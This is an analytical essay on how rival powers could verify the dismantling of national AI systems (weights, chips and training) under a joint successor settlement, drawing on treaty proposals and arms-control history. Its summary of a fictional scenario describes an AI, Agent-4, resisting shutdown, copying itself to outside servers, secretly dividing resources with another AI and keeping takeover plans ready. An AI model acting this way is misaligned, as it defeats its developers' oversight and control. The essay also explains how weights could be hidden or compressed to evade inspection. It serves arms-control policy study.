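# Verifying that rival powers have dismantled their national AI systems

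## What a joint successor settlement asks rival powers to give up

A joint successor settlement is a hypothetical way for rival powers to end a competition over advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The powers design and build one AI system together, the joint successor, and each dismantles its own national system. A national system is the advanced AI that a state or its companies control, along with the computer chips that run it and the means to train another. Dismantling it means deleting the AI model, decommissioning or converting the chips, and ending the training of new models.

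Each power would promise to dismantle its national AI systems, but each would do best if it kept them while the other dismantled its own. It would then have both a share in the joint successor and a system that no rival could match. A power with no wish to dominate might also cheat, either because it expects the other side to keep a copy or because it wants a fallback in case the joint successor turns out badly.

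How reliable verification must be depends on what a power could gain or lose by cheating. Suppose that, compared with honest compliance, a power that secretly keeps its system gains G if it goes undetected and loses L if the other side finds out, which happens with probability p. Cheating is then worthwhile on average when (1 − p)G > pL, or p < G/(G + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, a better than even chance of detection is enough to deter. If the gain is nine times the loss, the chance must exceed 90%. Nobody can put reliable numbers on G and L for advanced AI, and governments do not decide by averages alone. Verification raises p, penalties raise L, and removing the gain from withholding, the focus of an argument from 2009, reduces G. Penalties may be the weakest of these, since a hidden system powerful enough to be worth keeping might also protect its owner from punishment.

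### Wei Dai's argument for merging

The idea goes back at least to Wei Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008), a post to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI and the future of technology. Dai, a computer engineer, compared two ways for companies to cooperate. If they trade, they have to pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because one side knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of those costs but brings agency costs, the losses that arise when managers don't do what a firm's owners want.

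Dai argued that two AIs face the same choice, but that merging suits them much better. They build a third AI whose goal is a weighted average of their own, then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Because the agreed goal is part of the new AI's design, there are no ongoing agency costs. Each original AI has to check only once, during construction, that the new AI will pursue that goal. Dai thought this much easier than establishing what code an existing AI is running. This is intuitive because two parties who build a system together can both watch every step, while the owner of a finished system can show a visitor one program and run another.

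Dai's argument is about AIs, and it is somewhat weaker when applied to states, because governments cannot write down their aims as a formula and average them. Present-day AI also differs from the kind Dai had in mind, since developers train it instead of writing its behaviour as code that an inspector could read. Both sides could learn what went into the joint successor by watching its construction, but they would learn rather less about what it would do.

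For dismantlement, though, the difficult step is the transfer. A power that hands over a factory loses it, but one that hands over information still has it unless it also destroys its own copy. Dai does not explain how either party would check that the other had held nothing back. The post also suggests that minds that cannot merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a common goal, with a trusted third party checking the rewriting. Dai suspected that this process could stop when only two blocs remained, because nobody would be left to act as the third party. The United States and China are in something like that position. Other countries could supply inspectors, but it is hard to see which of them could compel either power to do anything.

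### Weights, chips and compute

A modern AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, computers run the model on huge amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights to improve its outputs. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the model means using them to calculate a response. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model. The weights are an ordinary computer file. A trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

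AI chips are processors that carry out many calculations at once. People in the field often call them GPUs because most descend from graphics processors. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, which provide electricity, cooling and connections between machines. Training depends especially on these connections because it spreads a single calculation over a great many chips that must constantly exchange results over very fast links. Running a finished model usually takes a much smaller group of chips, and separate groups can answer separate users without exchanging anything. An agreement can therefore hamper training by cutting the links while leaving much of the ordinary use of AI possible.

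This hardware is usually called compute. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, used the word in a May 2026 policy post for the chips on which developers train models. It also covers the chips that run models, and the amount of calculation that training or running them takes. The unit for that amount is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. An H100, a widely used AI chip from the US company Nvidia, can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training. A thousand H100s working for a hundred days at 40% of that rate would perform about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Proposed agreements often set their training thresholds in total FLOP.

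Because countries own many kinds of chip, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. A chip with twice an H100's computing power counts as two. The measure is somewhat crude. The later H200 counts as one H100e because it has the same computing power as the H100, even though its larger memory lets it run large models faster.

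### The Consensus-1 scenario

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that describes in detail how such a settlement might unfold. The AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, published it as a variation on *AI 2027*, its scenario of the year before. The new story changes two main assumptions: several American companies are close together in the race, and an AI whose goals conflict with its developer's resists attempts to shut it down. The story explores what strategy such an AI might follow. It does not propose a treaty, and its dates are not the group's central forecast.

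Agent-4, built by an American company, is the AI that resists. It allies with Deep-2, the leading Chinese system, against Elara-3, a rival American system that remains loyal to its makers. After a drone attack on a data centre and threats of nuclear war, the three AIs negotiate. They secretly divide the resources of outer space, with half going to Deep-2, a quarter to Agent-4 and a quarter to Elara-3 to manage on behalf of the United States and its allies. Governments publicly sign an arms control treaty, and the AIs design a new system, Consensus-1, to enforce both the treaty and the secret deal.

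Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and the plan calls for new chips that can run nothing else. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. Until then the treaty depends on measures that inspectors can check by looking:

- Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute.
- They cut the high-speed links between the remaining chips, so that nobody can use them for training, and inspectors from several countries stay on site.
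- Intelligence agencies search for undeclared compute, meaning chips that a party has kept out of its declaration, and hope that they have held it below 5% of the total.

The economic damage is severe, even though outside customers used only 13% of AI compute before the treaty. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the servers let auditors confirm that no training is under way, and the links are restored. The first new chips arrive in the spring. By the end of the year, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips, and a limit on the pace of AI development replaces the ban.

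These figures are invented, but they can be compared. If 90% of compute is off, 10% of the original total is still running legally. A hidden stock just under the 5% ceiling would be nearly half that size, and its owner would not have cut the links. In a world with 20 million H100e, the hidden stock would be nearly a million. The story's intelligence agencies "hope" to have stayed under the ceiling but cannot show that they did.

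The treaty also covers chips and training, but not the old weights. Earlier events in the story suggest that the weights would be hard to control. The US president orders Agent-4's developer to shut down every running instance of the model, but by then Chinese hackers have taken a full copy. The Chinese company that receives it eventually stops running it but keeps the weights in case it decides to run it again. Agent-4 meanwhile sends copies of itself to cryptocurrency-mining sites and small cloud providers, and later arranges for its weights to be posted on public websites.

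Consensus-1 is only partly a joint successor. Both sides' AIs help design it and it takes over most of the hardware, but the older systems survive. Until the new arrangement is secure, Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep their takeover plans ready in case the treaty collapses. A settlement between states would have to remove that option, and the story doesn't explain how.

### Three separate things to verify

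Any verification scheme has a prover, which claims to have complied, and a verifier, which checks the claim. In a settlement between two powers, each is both. The prover normally begins by declaring what it has. Nuclear inspectors check such a declaration for correctness, meaning that the declared items are as described, and for completeness, meaning that the prover left out nothing it should have declared. A declaration can be correct and still omit an important item.

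The distinction applies separately to each part of dismantlement.

| Promise | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights | The declared storage devices no longer hold the model | No other copy exists anywhere |
| Decommission the chips | The declared chips can no longer do AI work | The prover has no undeclared chips |
| End training | The declared data centres are not training a banned model | Nobody is training one at an undeclared site |

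To check that nothing has been left out, the verifier depends heavily on what it can learn without the prover's help. Arms control treaties use the term "national technical means" for a state's own ways of watching another, such as satellites and signals interception. These seem best suited to detecting training, because a large training run uses a lot of electricity and gives off a lot of heat for weeks or months. Chips in storage are harder to find, although factories and shippers will usually have records of them. Stored model weights are harder still, because a drive in a safe uses no power and looks like any other drive.

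The three promises also differ in how long they take to keep. Destroying a chip is final, and replacing it requires a very specialised factory. Deleting weights is final only if no copy remains. For the promise to end training, inspectors have to keep checking for as long as the settlement lasts. The capacity to train also depends partly on knowledge, which inspectors cannot remove. In the May 2026 post, Anthropic credited Chinese laboratories' near-parity with American ones to their talent, to loopholes in US export controls, and to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic competes with those laboratories and supports tighter controls, so its account is not neutral, but talent at least would survive any dismantlement.

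A breach of one promise need not ruin the settlement if the other two hold. Hidden weights are of little use to a power without the chips to run them, and a power with hidden chips but no weights would have to train a new model, which might be easier to detect. A party that keeps both is the dangerous case. Deletion would also achieve little for models whose weights are already public. MacCarthy (2026) pointed out in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that Chinese companies have typically let anyone download their weights. China is now moving to keep its most capable models closed, but no government can recall the copies that people around the world have already saved.

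Most of the detailed proposals for verifying promises about AI were designed to pause or limit its development, not to dismantle existing systems. For example, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its drafters describe their numerical thresholds as guesses, and note that the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of nuclear inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Methods designed for a pause carry over fairly well to chips and training, but may carry over less well to weights, because a pause can leave existing models in place.

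No government appears to have proposed a joint successor or the mutual dismantlement of national systems. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and planned to exchange methods for testing models. But President Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing the US lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November he and President Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent also wanted American laboratories to stay ahead. Some outside advocates of cooperation also ask for far less than dismantlement. Thomas Greminger,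 director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, called in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) for a light framework of shared definitions, minimum safeguards and collective responses to extreme risks.

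## Four views on whether dismantlement can be verified

Hardly any of the arguments below are about a joint successor. Most are about pausing or limiting AI, and the few about replacing two systems with one involve bargains between AIs, not between governments. The arguments fall into four fairly distinct positions.

### Verification would fail, and the cheat would gain

Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose any AI arms control with China. They do not discuss dismantlement, but their objections would apply to it with more force, since each side would be giving up more. Their argument has four main premises:

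1. China would sign in order to cheat. American law would hold American companies to the treaty, while Communist Party members would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it.
2. China is behind, both in AI models and in the hardware that runs them. A limit on everyone would give it time to catch up.
3. Inspectors would have nothing useful to count. One model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design a protein on the same day, with no visible change in any stock. The things that matter are chip time, weights, engineers and electricity, and in their view none of these suits inspections or ceilings.
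4. Democracies do not punish the violations they find. The other parties to the Treaty of Versailles knew that Germany was breaking it and lacked the will to respond. The Soviet Union, in their account, had an extremely poor record of compliance.

They conclude that the United States should deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access, and develop AI as fast as it can.

The Versailles example shows a failure of enforcement. Violations were almost certain to be detected but carried almost no penalty, so better inspections would not have helped. This is a reason against signing a settlement, but it is not evidence that verification fails.

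The claim about inspection seems right for weights and doubtful for chips. Dodge and Hochberg call hardware the most visible input, and they want strict controls on it, including "the chips already in the wild". If the United States can track chips well enough to deny them to China, inspectors with a treaty right of access could presumably track them too. Dodge and Hochberg do show that present controls leak. In February 2025, for example, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Cases like this don't show how much smuggling there is.

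People who worry about AI for different reasons agree with them about weights. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. Once other states know that a model exists, its owner may be unable to show them that every copy is gone, even if it has deleted them all. This particularly hurts an honest power, because it cannot earn its rival's confidence by complying, and the rival then has a reason to keep a copy of its own. The paper proposes monitoring the developer's chips for signs that someone is running the model and watching for leaks of the weights, but it concedes that the weights may have leaked before the monitoring began.

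Online debates about merging AIs have produced a more abstract version of the same scepticism. One participant described a merger in four steps: the two AIs agree on a design, build the joint AI in a place that both can monitor, gradually transfer their resources to it, and shut down. A critic replied that each side would be tempted to cheat at the last step, since it does best if only the other shuts down. The first participant thought that a well-designed process could ensure that any deviation helped the other side. The critic answered that almost every business deal they had seen involved some cheating, of a new kind each time, so failing to spot the trick was a bad sign. The critic also suspected that an AI able to prove that it always cooperates could fake the proof.

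No list of safeguards can fully rule out tricks that nobody has thought of. That is equally true of every arms control treaty, so it doesn't show that AI is a special case.

### Account for the chips, because weights cannot run without them

A second group accepts that weights are easy to hide and focuses on hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, imagined the United States and China checking a bilateral agreement, with each side willing to spend billions of dollars on evading it. They reasoned that AI development needs specialised chips, that fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, and that governments can restrict who gets them. If governments can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that those chips are not being used for dangerous development, they can be confident that none is happening in secret.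 Many of the technical tools do not exist yet, but inspectors with enough access can often do the same job. Scher and Thiergart want verification and enforcement to make cheating far harder, for instance by making a banned training run take more than 100 times as long.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, favour counting chips because electricity has too many other uses, while stored data and algorithms take up too little space. They treat declared and undeclared uses of compute as separate problems. A state that cheats will choose the route least likely to be detected, so a regime's overall chance of detection is roughly that of its weakest part. They therefore want six largely independent layers of checks: security features inside chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national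 intelligence. The last three, which rely on people, could start fairly soon, but a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress on them.

This group also reads the history of arms control differently. Baker's earlier study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI rules would be no greater than those nuclear arms control managed successfully. One such preparation is to set up an incomplete verification system early, so governments can close its gaps quickly once they want to. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* goes further and argues that inspections of whole laboratories already make a verified slowdown technically possible.

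This work is hard to apply to dismantlement because most of it is about training, and a power that has kept its old weights does not need to train anything. Scher and Thiergart warn that governance becomes "much more difficult" when the danger comes from running models that already exist. The best option they see is to confine a model's weights to a few secure buildings during and after training, which they say may be the only chance to monitor its use. That chance has largely passed for today's national systems, because no rival has tracked where the weights went.

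The size of the hidden operation matters too. Baker and colleagues aim to detect the use of thousands of advanced chips over several months. They exclude small deployments of the most capable models, though they say it is unclear whether a deployment has to be large to be dangerous. Running a single copy of a model takes few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a two-terabyte model would fit on 25 of them, or a few dozen with room for working data. That is perhaps a hundredth of the scale these methods are meant to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of hardware-based verification, also excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and leaves open whether anyone could use them to break an agreement.

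Baker and colleagues do see a possible way to cover small deployments. Chip security features and devices that intercept traffic between chips might keep a model contained, with its weights encrypted so that only approved chips can read them. This could protect a joint successor from the day its training starts, but it would do nothing about an unencrypted copy of an older model already on a drive somewhere.

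Scher and Thiergart also think it is probably futile to design methods now that would still work once superintelligent AI exists, because such a system might, for example, find ways to make advanced chips outside the supply chain that inspectors are watching. This matters because rival powers might only consider a joint successor when their national systems were approaching that level.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions something close to a joint successor, in which nations might hand the development of advanced AI to a joint international project and make certain kinds of development illegal outside it. That would stop new rivals to the project from appearing, but states would have to take a further step to give up the systems they already have.

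### Accept some cheating, but keep it too small to matter

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* set out Plan A, a strategy the group describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that both sides can audit. Their companies would keep building AI there, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. Plan A would supervise national systems rather than dismantle them, but its approach to cheating is relevant to dismantlement. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal has to be worth making even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can.

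The group argues that the two governments could use sales records and the size of data centres to trace almost all existing chips, 98.5% by its estimate. Because progress in AI depends heavily on compute, it expects a secret project using the remaining chips to move slowly, and calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. On this argument, the governments do not need perfect detection, but they do need to get what they want from the deal before that time is up. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, similarly report that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

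Dodge and Hochberg agree with Plan A's supporters that China is behind, but they treat this as a reason for the United States to refuse a deal. The AI Futures Project sees it as a reason to think China would accept one, because an enforced tie is better for China than losing.

On this view, verification can work only for a limited time, and hidden chips are only one reason. Another is that treaties break down. Alexander notes that New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, and once a university's computers are enough to train a dangerous AI, any state could hide what it needs. This is a problem for dismantlement because a promise to live without a national system has no end date. The joint successor might be able to take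 over the policing by the time verification fails. Plan A includes a similar step around 2040, when governments give AIs they have come to trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted that there would be so much time. The reader expected researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict publication and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. Another commenter asked what would then stop the two governments from secretly running such AIs, since both would know the algorithm. The first reader replied that the main benefit was delay. Plan A tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, but if that failed, even a small stock of hidden chips could pose a large threat.

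The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its estimate is uncertain. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, many team members had different intuitions about covert projects, and better modelling could improve the analysis a good deal. Friedman raises a more basic objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, disputing the claim that such a deal needs no trust. Each side would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Monitoring can show that a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give that state a reason to stay in the agreement as the balance of power shifts. This seems right, though it applies to arms control in general.

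Whether a hidden project is too small to matter depends on how much legal compute exists. Under Plan A the legal stock keeps growing, so a hidden stock shrinks as a share of the total. That share would not shrink if the powers scrapped their chips and stopped making new ones. One participant in the online discussion of the plan suggested that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A but might bring a real one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. A settlement that ends with a large joint successor should resemble Plan A in this respect. It would be most vulnerable after the national systems are dismantled and before the successor is fully running, a period of nearly a year in the Consensus-1 story. Building most of the successor before dismantling the national systems would be safer.

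### Design the settlement so that withholding gains nothing

It may also be possible to remove the reason for cheating. In 2009, Dai returned to the idea of merging in an online discussion with several others. In this version, two AIs build a joint machine that runs a program both have agreed on, then hand over their resources to it and shut down. The aim was to let AIs enforce agreements without a court, and Dai acknowledged assuming that the necessary technology would be available.

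One participant objected that somebody has to go first, and that each side needs some way to observe that the other has irrevocably given up its power. Dai proposed designing the joint machine to respond to a refusal. If one side fails to hand over its resources, the machine acts exactly as the other side would have acted. It carries out the cooperative plan only if both sides hand over their resources.

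A gets c if both sides hand over their resources and d if there is no deal. If B delivers and A refuses, the machine uses B's resources as B would, so A faces the same opponent as before and gets d. A agreed to the deal because c is larger than d, so refusing makes it worse off. Going first is also safe, because if A delivers and B refuses, the machine uses A's resources on A's behalf and A again gets d.

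The participants also worked out a more general result. They treated the merger as a game in which each player submits a joint plan and a fallback strategy. If the plans match, the machine carries out the plan, and if they differ, each side's fallback applies. A player's security level is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other player does:

v = max over its own strategies of (min over the other's strategies of its payoff)

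Rational players can sustain any joint plan that gives each of them at least v. A player offered less than v would do better to refuse, but otherwise refusing gains it nothing, because the other side's fallback can hold it down to v. Dai added that a separate step for handing over resources does not change this result, since a failure to deliver can also trigger the fallbacks.

All of this assumes that the machine can see what each side has handed over. Suppose instead that A delivers every declared chip and file but keeps a secret copy of its model, worth h to it, on chips that nobody knows about. The machine sees a complete transfer and cooperates, so A gets c + h. If the machine discovers the copy, with probability p, and starts acting as B would, A gets roughly d. Keeping the copy pays on average when

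(1 − p)(c + h) + pd > c, which simplifies to (1 − p)h > p(c − d).

This is the earlier condition for cheating, (1 − p)G > pL, with h as the gain and c − d as the loss. Dai's construction works for declared resources but does not cover a secret copy, because it makes the penalty automatic without making discovery more likely. If the successor cannot observe the copy, p is zero and a power gains by keeping a copy of any value. Deterring a power from keeping a copy worth a tenth as much as the deal (h = 0.1 × (c − d)) would take a 9% chance of detection.

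The penalty could be heavier than c − d, because by the time of the discovery the successor would control A's old chips as well as B's. But a severe automatic penalty is dangerous when the evidence may be wrong. An honest power could lose everything to a false alarm or to evidence its rival planted, so it might refuse to sign.

Participants in these discussions suggested two additions. The first was to transfer resources visibly and in stages. This helps with chips, since a power that has handed over half of its chips has only half left, but not with weights. The second was to reward disclosure. B could commit in advance to giving A a larger share if A reveals a hidden advantage and a check confirms it. A would then have a reason to declare a secret system if the reward was worth more than h.

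Critics replied that merely admitting to a secret weakens it, and that rewarding strength encourages both sides to arm before they negotiate. The proposal's defender answered that rational AIs would bargain over the predicted result of an arms race without running one. Governments are much worse than rational AIs at agreeing on such predictions. An amnesty for late declarations might still be worth including, because it does little harm if there is nothing to declare.

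Plan A includes a cruder method with the same purpose. Each side keeps its newest computers where the other can reach them, so a government that breaks the deal would probably lose them. This method also works only for computers whose location both sides know.

### The questions that divide these views

Much of the disagreement comes down to six questions:

- **What does the settlement cover?** Tracking chips goes a long way if the main promise is to stop training. It goes much less far if the promise includes every existing model, and some models may be small enough to run on a laptop.
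- **Can an owner prove that it has erased a declared machine?** If not, even an honest power cannot show that it has complied, with the hardware sitting in front of the inspectors.
- **Can anyone rule out other copies?** Hardly anyone on any side claims that this is possible for weights alone. They disagree about whether a settlement can survive without it.
- **How much compute could a power hide?** A few dozen chips could run one copy of a large model. Improving that model, or using it on a scale that changes the balance of power, would probably take far more.
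- **What does past disarmament show?** Dodge and Hochberg cite Versailles and the Soviet Union, and Baker cites nuclear arms control. Part of the difference is that Versailles failed after the violations were known, while Baker asked whether inspectors could find them.
- **How much would one hidden copy matter?** If it is worth little beside a stronger joint successor, even modest odds of detection could deter a power from keeping it. If it could decide a conflict, detection would have to be nearly certain.

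## Which AI systems and materials an agreement must cover

Inspectors can check a declaration only if the agreement defines what it must include. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles defined them by range, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals, but no single measurement identifies a powerful AI. A definition that is too narrow lets a power legally keep its national system by describing it as something else, and one that is too broad makes inspectors spend their time on the AI in hospital scanners and spam filters. The parties could define covered systems by the compute used to develop a model, by its performance in tests, by naming particular models, or by who controls them.

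### Training compute

The fullest worked text comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. Their draft revises the one from If Anyone Builds It, and its limits likewise apply only to new training:

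| Size of the run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Above 10^23 FLOP, if the run is post-training | Ban |
| Between 10^22 FLOP and the ban | Report in advance, and start only with written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval |

A training run is any computation that adjusts a model's weights. Pre-training is the run that first sets them, using large datasets, before anyone adapts the model to a particular task. Post-training is any training after that. It also includes all further training of models that existed before the agreement took effect, so nobody can continue pre-training an old model under the looser pre-training limit. The draft counts operations either at 16-bit precision or in the format the developer actually used, whichever gives the higher total, so developers can't get a run under the limit by switching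 to less precise arithmetic.

The draft also requires governments to register any cluster of more than 16 H100e within 120 days, listing its location, chip types, serial numbers and connections. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links faster than 25 gigabits per second join them, or if they work together on a job. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a 16-H100e cluster would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

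Inspectors would apply the rule before the run starts. They would see the code, the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP, and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Either government could refuse to approve the run. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, a run counted as approved if the inspecting agency did not respond within 30 days. Compute suits inspection because inspectors can calculate the maximum size of a run from the number of chips and days, even if they never see the model.

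There is no agreed compute threshold for a ban. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, but only four of them set thresholds, and the level at which their bans start varies a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

A threshold based on training compute also misses some capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four techniques that let a developer reach frontier abilities while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model runs. Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further to change its behaviour, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The EU's AI Act has the same gap. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25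 FLOP, but attaches no duty to the compute used in running it.

### Tests, names and control

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models by what they can do, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. This problem mostly disappears in a dismantlement, where the models already exist and inspectors can test them. Testing can also catch a strong model regardless of how it was made, including a small one distilled from a large one.

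The owner wants the model to fail, so it could train the model to answer badly or show inspectors a weaker one. Scores also rise when a model gets more compute for each question, so the parties would have to fix a computing budget as well as a pass mark. Even an honest score may be of limited use. *The Closing Window* notes that benchmarks often miss important abilities and that it is hard to turn a result into a level of risk. The draft agreement has the same problem, because it defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector can test for. It therefore presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

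A list of named models avoids arguments about measurement. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the ships each navy had to scrap. For AI, the list could cover each side's best-known systems, and inspectors could identify a listed file by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. But models are harder to list than ships, because one name may refer to hundreds of files and changing a single weight produces a different hash. A list also omits any model its developer has never announced. It would work best as a minimum, with a clause that also covers everything derived from the listed models.

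If an agreement defines coverage by control, a power must declare every advanced model that it, its companies or its agencies can use. Scher and colleagues take a similar approach to training, under which each government must obey the limits and must not permit anyone in its jurisdiction to break them. Defining coverage by control includes secret and small models, and there is no threshold that a power could stay below to avoid declaring a model. Inspectors would have to work from ownership records, contracts and data centre access accounts, which may not show who actually has the weights. The definition also doesn't identify which models are powerful enough to matter.

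An agreement would probably combine these methods because they serve different purposes. It could require whoever controls a model to declare it, and list well-known systems by name. It could then use a compute threshold to cover unlisted models and tests to decide disputed cases.

### Rules for models that already exist

The draft agreement lets owners keep running their existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, many of them published. They thought it feasible to prevent large modifications to these models, but not to prevent their use, and they did not consider the models of that time dangerous enough to need tighter restrictions. In a dismantlement, each side has to give up those older models, so the agreement would need further rules.

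An agreement could require the deletion of any model whose training compute exceeded a threshold, counting the compute used to train every model it was derived from. Otherwise an owner could fine-tune a 10^26 FLOP model with another 10^22 FLOP and declare the result as a small model. Models trained from scratch on a covered model's outputs need a separate rule, because they don't inherit its weights.

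Inspectors would also need a way to establish how much compute went into a model after the fact. For a model that uses all its weights at every step, a common approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where tokens are the word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. An inspector can count the weights in the file, but the number of tokens has to come from the owner's records. An owner who understates it tenfold can make the model look ten times smaller. Access to the original training logs is therefore worth writing into the agreement.

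The limit on unregistered clusters would have to change too. Scher and colleagues set it at 16 H100s with training in mind, but 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory. *The Closing Window* puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, so a power could run one of them on a cluster it never has to declare. If the chips were H200s, the same limit would allow about 2.3 terabytes. A limit on memory would fit dismantlement better than one on computing speed. *The Closing Window* mentions a memory limit for unmonitored clusters, as a defence against training spread over many small sites.

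### What a system could be restored from

Final weights are the obvious thing to delete, but they aren't the only route back to a national system.

| Material | What its holder could restore | Can the owner destroy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The whole system, at once | Yes, one copy at a time |
| Intermediate checkpoints, saved during training | The system, after the rest of the training | Yes, but one run can leave a great many |
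| Compressed versions | Most of the system, from a smaller file | Yes, but small files are easier to hide |
| Fine-tuned versions | The system with altered behaviour | Yes, if the agreement treats them as the same model |
| Smaller models trained on its outputs | Some of its abilities | Yes, if someone can show where they came from |
| Training data | A new system, after a full training run | Partly, since much of it comes from public sources |
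| Training code | A quicker start on that run | Yes, but its authors could write it again |
| Know-how | A quicker start, with fewer mistakes | No |

A power that keeps a checkpoint or weights needs less computing to rebuild a model, and how much less depends on how much training remains. Suppose the original run took 10^26 FLOP. Repeating it in a hundred days would take about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed. Starting from a checkpoint nine-tenths of the way through, the power could finish in the same time with 2,900 chips. If it had kept the pre-trained weights and lost only a fine-tuned version, 290 chips or fewer would probably be enough.

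An agreement that mentions only released models would leave out the copies made during training. *The Closing Window* explains that developers train frontier models with many copies of the weights on different hardware and save versions, called checkpoints, throughout. Early checkpoints are worth less, and the parties could reasonably exempt those below the compute threshold.

Compression makes a model easier to hide and to run. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two bytes shrinks a trillion-weight model from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The smaller model would fit on seven H100 chips instead of 25. Because the compressed file has a different hash, inspectors searching for exact copies would miss it.

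It is hard to prove that a model was distilled from another, meaning trained on its outputs, because a model's file doesn't reliably record what it was trained on and AI outputs can look like any other text. The agreement should also cover saved outputs, since a power could delete a model, keep a few billion words of its answers, and use them to train a smaller model later.

Destroying data and code would delay rebuilding somewhat, but the people who used them would remember the main choices. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Their draft agreement would ban some research and have governments interview researchers to check compliance. They cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it. Such rules can discourage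 people from using what they know, but no one can confirm that they have forgotten it.

A joint successor makes it harder to remove either power's ability to rebuild its national system, because building the successor requires the same data, code and expertise. Engineers from each side would also learn the other side's best methods. A settlement should therefore assume that both powers could train national systems again, and rely on chip controls to stop them.

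### Published, military, company and allied systems

Some published AI models are dangerous, and nobody can withdraw them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI in which one such model, GLM 5.3, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. Running a dangerous model may not require a large computer. The best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

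The practical course is to exempt models that were public on a fixed date and ban large-scale post-training of them, as Scher and colleagues propose. The date should fall before negotiations begin. Otherwise, a power could publish its national system just before signing and keep using it legally. The exempt models also set a capability level below which destroying a national system adds little security, since anybody could download one as good. That level would keep rising unless both sides stopped publishing stronger models.

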